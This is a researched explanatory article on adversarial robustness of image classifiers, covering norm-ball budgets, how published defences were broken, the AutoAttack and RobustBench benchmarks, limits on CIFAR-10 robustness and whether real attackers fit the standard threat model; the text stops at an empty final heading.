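On MNIST, the budget must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this to cast doubt on an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is impossible against an effective attack. A budget of 0.3 is below that limit and is also less than half of 0.76, the smallest L-infinity distance between digits of different classes in Goodfellow's comparison (which left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s). The balls around digits of different classes in that comparison therefore don't overlap, and a classifier could in principle be right everywhere inside them.

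There is no such argument for 8/255 or 4/255. People can still recognise a frog or a ship after much larger changes, so both values are too small by Goodfellow's rule that epsilon should be as large as possible without changing the true class. They fit the idea of a barely visible change better, but they were also small enough for the available defences to have some success. On CIFAR-10, the best network of 2017 had below 50% accuracy against attacks at 8/255, which gave other researchers a score to beat.

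## How were defences tested, and how much progress did the leaderboards record?

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. A weak attack misses adversarial examples, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested about thirty published defences with better attacks and found most of them far weaker than reported. Researchers then adopted a standard attack and a public leaderboard, which together show how far the best scores have risen since 2018.

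### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack proves little, because ruling out an adversarial example means showing that no change within the ball fools the network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that for Lp balls this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method for it is known.

The difficulty comes from units switching on and off as the input changes. A typical unit in an image network outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods would quickly find the most damaging change. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Fifty units allow about 10¹⁵, and networks for CIFAR-10 have many thousands of units. Exact methods save time by ruling out many patterns at once, but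 that only helps up to a certain network size.

In practice, researchers attack the network and report how many inputs it still labels correctly. The RobustBench software guide by Croce and colleagues includes a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 46 of which the network labels correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack at 8/255 leaves 29 correct, for a robust accuracy of 58%. A better version of PGD, run on the same network, leaves 27. Attacking those 27 with the same method but a different loss breaks one more, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%.

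Random testing would be even less informative. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it at once.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because it counts only the pictures for which there is a proof of robustness. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard has proofs for 32.24% of the test pictures and withstands attack on 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures and is therefore known to within half a point, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Certified bounds are usually much too low to be useful for networks that were not trained with a proof in mind, so Croce and colleagues rank networks only by their accuracy under attack.

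### Three rounds of refutation

Some researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting attacked pictures rather than trying to label them correctly. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten such detectors and got past all of them. They considered attackers who did not know a detector was present, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew the method but not its exact settings. An attacker who knows about the detector can treat it as part of the model and use gradients to search for a change that produces the wrong label without triggering the detector.

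Some of the detectors failed even against an attacker unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner tested this attacker only to show this, but later papers cited their work as a precedent for testing only against this kind of attacker. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having been clearer and asked people to stop doing this.

The second round came in 2018, when Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had just accepted. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which means they disrupted the gradients that attackers follow without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't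 change the picture. A larger change that pushes the pixel to the next level can still flip the label.

Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the label with the real defence in place, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were a smooth function, such as one that leaves the picture unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction. Other defences made random changes to the picture, such as resizing it, so that each gradient was different. The attacker gets round these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

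They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly with such methods. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. The three researchers had spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them, which was one reason Carlini and colleagues later urged everyone to release code and trained models.

By 2020 most authors knew they should test defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried to. Florian Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them with attacks designed for each one. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. As a pixel changes, different values win, so the output changes abruptly and the local gradient is a poor guide for an attack. On the RobustBench leaderboard,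 a network with this defence has 18.50% accuracy under the standard attack and 7.40% when the attack uses many more restarts. An adaptive evaluation of another network with the same defence found 0.16% accuracy.

This failure is harder to excuse as ignorance, because the researchers had accepted the principle of adaptive testing but still attacked their own work less effectively than outsiders did. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They attribute eight of these refutations to the 2018 paper, though its own summary lists seven. They explain that refutations came in batches because researchers don't consider breaking a single defence publishable, so people writing attack papers tend to look for a new kind of failure that many defences share.

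### Hardness inversion and the 2019 guidelines

A reader can sometimes spot a bad evaluation without running any code. White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so they should succeed at least as often. If a paper reports that they succeed less often, its white-box attack isn't working properly. Researchers call this pattern hardness inversion because the defence appears to do better on the harder test.

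The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include several checks of this kind:

- Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, on nearly every picture and not only on average.
- Attacks on the network itself should beat attacks transferred from a substitute.
- A larger budget should always help the attacker, and with a large enough one the network should do no better than guessing.
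- Random noise of the same size should do less damage than any of these attacks.

Transferred attacks reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network the least and the strongest PGD run reduced it the most, which is the expected order. This order doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since all the attacks may be failing.

Most of the other advice concerns ways authors fool themselves, such as testing with the same attack that the defence trained on or running several nearly identical attacks. The guidelines also recommend judging attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools the model on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and a second fools it on pictures 31 to 70. Each attack succeeds on 40% of the pictures, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 70%, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

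Carlini and colleagues also limited what people who break defences can claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, people may learn something useful from an L-infinity attack, but it doesn't refute the claim. The first item on their checklist is not to follow the checklist mindlessly. They expected some worthless defences to satisfy every item, and they knew that some of the best ones, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not.

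Five years later, papers were still failing the simplest of these checks. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Carlini breaks a defence published earlier the same year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The classifier has 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini runs the paper's own attack, accuracy rises to 100% on the subset of pictures tested. The attack follows the gradient and is meant to lower accuracy, so this is an extreme case of the pattern above. Carlini then changes one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy falls to 5%. The talk is undated, but Carlini speaks of the four years since a 2020 paper and calls the 2013 discovery about ten years old, which suggests 2024.

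The broken paper shows that reviewers at a top conference accepted an evaluation whose result made no sense, though one paper is little evidence about a field's best work, as Carlini acknowledges in the talk. In the slides for an earlier talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini complained that the field kept publishing defences that undergraduates then broke. He also credited researchers with learning how to evaluate a defence correctly, "if you try hard".

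### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most authors do not try that hard to break their own defences, so in 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

1. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In ordinary PGD, a badly chosen step size can make the attack fail, and the choice is up to the person running it. This version raises the ordinary training loss, called cross-entropy.
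2. The second is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. ("Logits" are the network's raw class scores.)
3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and aims at particular wrong classes in turn.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help, so it can work where gradients mislead.

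The second attack exists because a network can hide its gradients by being overconfident. Suppose the three highest scores for a picture of a frog are 10 for frog, 7 for bird and 4 for cat. Cross-entropy is then about 0.05, and its gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, every label stays the same, but the loss shrinks to roughly e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero along with the gradient. The new loss is based on the ratio

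(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest).

In both cases this is 0.5, since 3/6 = 300/600, and the attacker can push it down as before.

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, which began in 2020 and soon held more than 120 evaluations. They ran the attack themselves instead of relying on published figures, and for almost every network it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Two earlier competitions at the NeurIPS conference had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences of their year. The earlier RobustML website collected outside evaluations, but people did not submit them often enough. Researchers who invented new attacks usually tried them on the same two well-known defences, and some of the attacks may have become specialised to those.

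RobustBench's standardised test, AutoAttack, cannot deal with every kind of defence, so the leaderboard admits only classifiers that meet three conditions. Their gradients must in general not be zero, they must always give the same output for the same image, and they must not solve an optimisation problem to classify it. Croce and colleagues observe that defences that break these rules mostly just hinder gradient attacks, with the exception of methods that come with proofs of robustness, such as randomized smoothing. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable test of some defences to an unreliable test of all of them.

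People may also design defences to do well on a fixed test. The leaderboard therefore lists two robust accuracies for each network, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest attack anyone has reported, and ranks networks by the second. The two are the same or nearly so for most entries. But a 2021 defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record at the time, and 64.20% once the evaluators added adversarial examples transferred from the network the defence was built on.

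The current record depends on the same distinction. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operator that removes small variations in its internal values. The idea is that attacks depend on these variations more than correct labelling does. However, the operator also has a zero gradient for these variations, and BPDA was designed for that situation. The table compares each MeanSparse network with the one it started from.

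| Dataset (ε = 8/255) | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

RobustBench attributes all three lower figures to PGD with BPDA. In each case the apparent gain disappears, and the modified network scores slightly below the original. Nothing in the table suggests that MeanSparse helps, though this doesn't prove that it does harm, since every figure is an upper bound.

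The strength of a standard attack can depend on how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation budgets, to the best combined result of all the attacks. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attributed such differences to small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Anyone who tested a classifier with the second library's version would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

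### Can AI agents break defences?

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and their success is easy to check automatically, so they are a natural task for AI agents. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini, Rando and colleagues give an agent a paper describing a defence, along with its code. The agent must write a program that produces adversarial examples against the defence.

To assemble the benchmark, the researchers searched 612,495 arXiv papers and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples and 1,652 that might propose defences. They narrowed these to 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods, but could get only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, but an outsider trying to check a published defence would often have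 been unable to run its code.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. Carlini, Rando and colleagues added 24 more from a self-study course, where the teachers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to read. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the research implementations. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research implementations. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence did not help it much. These results date from March 2025, and the models are now well out of date. The gap between the exercises and the real code is still informative, because it shows how much of the work in an adaptive attack is understanding somebody else's program.

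### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

The leaderboard lets readers compare defences from different years under the same attack. The table lists the networks that noticeably raised the best score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each network scored under the strongest known attack on it.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training with PGD |
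| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without labels |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Larger network, extra photographs |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures, altered architecture |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network |

The first row is the defence by Mądry and colleagues, which has lost less than two percentage points of robust accuracy since their own tests. Others did much worse, including two from ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%, hardly better than the 0% of a network with ordinary training.

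In April 2026, the 2024 network was still first on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher score, not listed there, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a vision transformer, whereas nearly all earlier record holders were WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Vision transformers had seemed to need more data than CIFAR-10 offers, so they added 50 million synthetic pictures and trained for up to 10,000 passes. The robust score comes from their own tests, and the leaderboard lists no outside attack on the network. The score is 1.3 points above the 2024 record. MeanSparse lost a gain of about that size under closer examination, though a plain transformer has no comparable operator to hide its gradients.

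Carlini describes this history as a plateau. In the 2024 talk, he recalls that progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, which made him optimistic. If that trend had continued, it would have reached something like 90% by the date of the talk. Instead, by his count, researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem".

Judging by the best scores, progress slowed but did not stop. The best score rose by nearly 22 points between the 2018 and October 2020 entries, and by about 8 points in the four years after that. The later gain cut the remaining errors by almost a quarter, and clean accuracy rose as well. But much of the improvement came from more data and computing power, not from new ideas about robustness. The October 2020 architecture reached only 57.14% when the same project trained it without the extra photographs.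 All the entries in the table use some form of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust network with older robust networks, so a reader can't easily see how much accuracy robust networks lose on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of normally trained networks. The table shows average losses in percentage points. Its last column includes only networks for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

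| Leaderboard | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Loss against best ordinary network | Loss against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network may also have a better design or far more training data. The last column gives a fairer comparison and still shows a loss on every leaderboard. The largest is on CIFAR-100, where the network must distinguish 100 classes instead of ten.

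These averages also include many old networks, since the CIFAR-10 entries go back to 2018. Bunzel names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network. The ranking uses accuracy under AutoAttack rather than under the best known attack, but the 2024 record holder has almost the same clean accuracy, so the estimated loss of clean accuracy barely changes. (Several of Bunzel's figure captions give much lower accuracies than the paper's tables, but the leaderboard figures match the tables.) The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, which is a sign that fewer people were submitting defences.

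### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the model that currently leads RobustBench, argue in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that nobody can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. They attribute this partly to flaws in the test.

They first asked how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss, which for synthetic pictures of perfect quality is

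L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Converted into accuracy, that remainder corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%. To get there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

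The formula was useful in practice. According to it, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and a network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computing power, scored about one point higher. The ceiling is much less certain, because it is extrapolated to hundreds of millions of times the computing power of their best network, and it applies to one family of architectures and one way of training.

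They therefore checked it against human performance. Their best network mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 tried to label these attacked pictures, and the three people then labeled the originals. On average, the people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If they would have labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula.

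Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. Most of these no longer showed any clear object. In the other 39%, the network and most of the labelers gave the same wrong label, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle.

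People can recognise CIFAR-10 pictures through much heavier noise, but an attack on a robust network, unlike noise, targets features that people also use, such as the outline of a head. It has to, because the network has learned to ignore faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 per value is sometimes enough to alter such features. The better the defence, the more often an attack will break the test's assumption that every picture in the ball keeps its original label.

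The study is small, and its design favours a low human score. All three participants belonged to the team, and they saw only pictures that a strong network had already misclassified, many of them hard to recognise even before the attack. The 90.46% also doesn't measure how robust people are, since nobody designed the changes to fool them. Even so, the 727 pictures count against Carlini's remark that any five-year-old could solve this task, because adults also get some of the best network's misclassified pictures wrong.

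Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network is still about 17 points behind, so invalid pictures account for only part of its shortfall. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving such pictures out of the benchmark, but AutoAttack produces different pictures for each network, and attacks on a better network may make other pictures invalid. Someone would then have to inspect the attacked pictures again for each new record, and the norm ball was supposed to make that inspection unnecessary.

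## Did the standard rules describe any real attacker?

Many papers on defences began by warning that small perturbations put deployed systems at risk. In 2018, Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl asked which systems and which attackers these warnings referred to. They did not object to studying the norm ball to learn how networks generalise, but they did object to papers that claimed to improve security. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic case in which an attacker would have to follow those rules, and they could not find one for the standard rules.

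### Five kinds of attacker

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by the inputs they can submit, which it calls the action space. Some attackers must start from an input they are given, while others can start from any input they choose. Attackers also differ in what the finished input has to look like or do.

| Action space | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
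|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People can't tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still has the same content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks like a real input to a person | Disguise that must pass a camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries a certain content or payload | Spam, malware |
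| Unconstrained input | Free | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who wants to show a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid must get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted one. The viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of somebody's television screen, and pirates already use such tricks. A person who posts intimate pictures of somebody else to harass them is in a similar position. The picture must still clearly show the victim, but nobody will compare it with the original.

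For the third category, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a building whose camera system stores the faces of a group of banned people. The guards don't know these faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. Any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that looks like an ordinary face. Another example is a voicemail or television advertisement that contains a hidden command to a voice assistant. This example requires the extra assumptions that someone is in the room to become suspicious and that the assistant doesn't reveal the attack by confirming the command aloud.

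Spammers and malware authors make their inputs from scratch and only need the advertisement to be readable or the program to work. A thief alone with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

That leaves the first category, which is closest to the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could see. They granted that subtlety would help many attackers, for example by letting them deny the attack or repeat it for longer before anyone noticed. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start with a different picture, so a defender can't count on the attacker to stay within the limit.

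Even an attacker who needed an invisible change could make one outside the norm ball. If someone shifts a picture of a white line on a black background one pixel to the left, few people will notice. Yet the pixels along the line's edges go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity size of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Raising epsilon to include the shift would also allow changes that anyone could see. Visibility also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to look carefully, which no norm of the change can reflect.

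### The scenarios that papers used as motivation

When defence papers did mention a concrete threat, they seldom discussed it at length. Gilmer and colleagues examined the usual threats and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

The most common example was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, and they work in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with a subtle pattern. The best-known experiment with real signs used conspicuous black and white stickers, so it did not follow the standard rules. Cars also have to cope with missing or misleading signs when no one is attacking them, because signs blow down in the wind and pedestrians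 wear T-shirts with road signs on them.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale, in answer to the objection that somebody would notice and report a badly altered sign. He suspects that small perturbations fascinate researchers because it feels wrong for a model to make a clear mistake when the scene has hardly changed. That is a good reason to study them, but it is unrelated to what an attacker wants.

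People who write malware are real attackers, and they can change their code in any way that keeps it working. Sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part of the program and randomise the routine that decrypts it, which changes most of the file. Malware writers don't start with a malicious file drawn at random and then change as few of the detector's features as possible. At least two defence papers nevertheless limited the attacker to a small L0 change in the features that the detector extracts.

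In the face-recognition scenario, an attacker wears specially printed glasses to pass as a particular person at a checkpoint. If a guard is on duty, the attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard. If there is no guard, the glasses don't have to be discreet. The fraud on record fits this analysis. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

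Another proposal was a licence plate with a subtle pattern that traffic cameras misread. A driver might well want the plate to look normal to the police. But people can review the photographs, and a driver who is ticketed by mistake can contest it, so a misreading mainly ensures that a person looks at the plate. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs, or some fake mud, would defeat the human reviewer too. The same problem arises if an attacker alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch, and the bank will reverse the payment. A forged cheque that shows the larger amount would pass this comparison.

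The plates and cheques suggest that a realistic case would need someone who looks at the input closely enough to object to a visible change, but no one who checks the classifier's output before the damage is done. In all five scenarios, either no one looks at the input that closely or a person can catch the error afterwards.

Gilmer and colleagues thought some papers on attacks avoided this problem. They praised work on spam in which researchers noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and built a filter that could withstand misspellings. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it dealt with something spammers were actually doing. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers writing defence papers either to find a realistic attacker in this way or to give a reason other than security for studying small perturbations.

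### The test set attack

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also proposed the test set attack as a quick check on whether a set of rules makes sense. The attacker submits an unaltered picture and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence the paper surveyed was open to this attack, because they all made some errors on the test set. Many defences make the attack easier, because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

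Adversarial training made it easier for an attacker to find errors by submitting random CIFAR-10 test pictures. The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 misclassified 12.7% of unmodified test pictures, so the attacker would need about eight tries on average to find an error. The same architecture with ordinary training misclassified 4.8%, so the attacker would need about 21.

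People do attack classifiers in roughly this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted after fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The users had no access to the model and, presumably, no expertise. Some staged a joke, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but an unaltered granola bar and a traffic cone also fooled the app.

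The argument also has some mathematical support. In separate work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and other researchers proved that any classifier with some test error must have errors close to most inputs. The networks they trained were already almost as robust in L2 as their test error allowed, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Even when the error rate was below one in a hundred million, an attacker could reliably find a mistake. Nobody has shown that such a tight relation holds for photographs, and on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen a great deal since 2018 without clean accuracy passing that of ordinary networks.

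In a separate subsection of the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack. He pointed out that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use a model. The error rate on random inputs matters when nobody is attacking, but security also depends on how easily an attacker can find inputs that cause errors, whether those inputs work on other models, and whether they work every time. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each picture. Together, these versions fill no volume in the space of possible pictures, so random sampling would never hit one. But anyone can compute them, and nearly all of them cause errors on most undefended models.

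Much depends on whether the attacker can choose the picture. A troll who wants to get any offensive image onto a website can try images from a large collection until one passes the filter, and a robust network with more ordinary errors is then the worse choice. An attacker who must get one particular picture past the classifier gains nothing from its errors on other pictures, and Goodfellow's reliable method is much more useful. But this second attacker fits the standard rules only if larger changes to the picture are also ruled out, and the paper found no such attacker.

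### How often must an attacker be present?

A defence that costs clean accuracy does harm whenever nobody is attacking, so its value depends on how often somebody is. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Write C₀ and C₁ for clean accuracy without and with the defence, and R₀ and R₁ for robust accuracy. Without the defence, the classifier's overall accuracy is (1 − p)C₀ + pR₀, and with it (1 − p)C₁ + pR₁. The two are equal when

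p = (C₀ − C₁) / [(C₀ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₀)].

Suppose that a defence costs 7.59 points of clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy from 0 to 53.44%, which is within the usual range for CIFAR-10 leaderboard entries. The break-even share is then

7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44) ≈ 12.4%.

If attackers target 1,244 of 10,000 inputs, the defence corrects about 665 errors on those inputs and introduces about 665 new ones on the rest. If they target fewer, the classifier makes fewer mistakes without the defence. For a road-sign classifier, attackers would have to tamper with about one sign in eight for the defence to break even.

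Gilmer and colleagues give an example from an earlier study by Goodfellow and two other researchers. It compared an undefended network with two defended ones and plotted each network's performance against the share of inputs that were attacked. One defence, adversarial logit pairing, was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other, a form of training with PGD, had better clean accuracy than logit pairing and better robust accuracy than the undefended network, but it was never the best choice at any attack rate. The undefended network did better when attacks were rare, and logit pairing did better when they were common.

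Better defences are worth using even when attacks are rarer. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues breaks even when about 15% of inputs are attacks. The 2024 record holder, compared with the best ordinary network, breaks even at about 7%.

These figures all rest on the same assumptions:

- Every error costs the same. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the 12.4% falls to 1.4%. For a spam filter the adjustment goes the other way, since losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.
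- The measured robust accuracy is correct. It is really an upper bound, so the true break-even share may be higher. The 7.1% comes from a test with a ten-step attack, which is fairly weak by later standards.
- Attackers keep to the norm ball. Suppose half of them switch to a visible change that fools both networks every time. The defence then helps against only the other half, and the 12.4% rises to about 22%. If all of them switch, no amount of attacking makes the defence worthwhile.

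The last assumption matters most. Better numbers in the formula can correct the first two, but an attacker who changes methods bypasses the defence altogether, and the five scenarios suggest that most attackers could do so easily.

### What attackers do in practice

The 2018 argument relied on imagined cases, described as sketches. At a July 2022 meeting on machine learning security at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) followed up with data from companies.

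The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. A security company then gave them access to phishing pages from a commercial deep-learning detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human analysts, although NIST's account gives the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers picked out 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which are decades-old tricks, and nothing suggested that they had used an optimisation method.

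Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook catches spam. Its system has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including the repeated queries that black-box attacks depend on, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which action caused it or even that a classifier was involved. An attacker who could fool the network in the last layer would still have to get past the other three layers.

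Researchers who publish attacks usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. A criminal might well prefer the third-place method, because a few hundred extra queries may cost less than days of an expert's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the cost of people's work.

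Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't prove that no attacker uses gradients. The phishing sample is also biased, because it consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The Incident Database has a similar limitation, since people can report only the attacks they notice.

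Using gradients is also separate from making small changes. An attacker can stay inside a norm ball without computing a gradient, as in Square Attack, or use gradients to design a change that anyone can see. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. So even if the title of the 2023 study were true of every attacker, some of them may still make small changes. The cropped and blurred pages are more direct evidence about the size of attackers' changes, because those changes are large in any Lp norm.

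People sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same phishing data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) takes the data as a sign that criminals are turning to adversarial techniques, but notes that these criminals rely on knowledge of phishing and that their methods may differ from those used in computer vision. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an adversarial example, since a page with a cropped logo is one in the broad sense but not under the standard rules.

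Lists of real-world attacks should also be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases described as real, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. Academics carried out others against working products, without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a reason to. NIST also lists successful evasions of commercial filters for malware and email, but notes that these were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild.

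### What practitioners report

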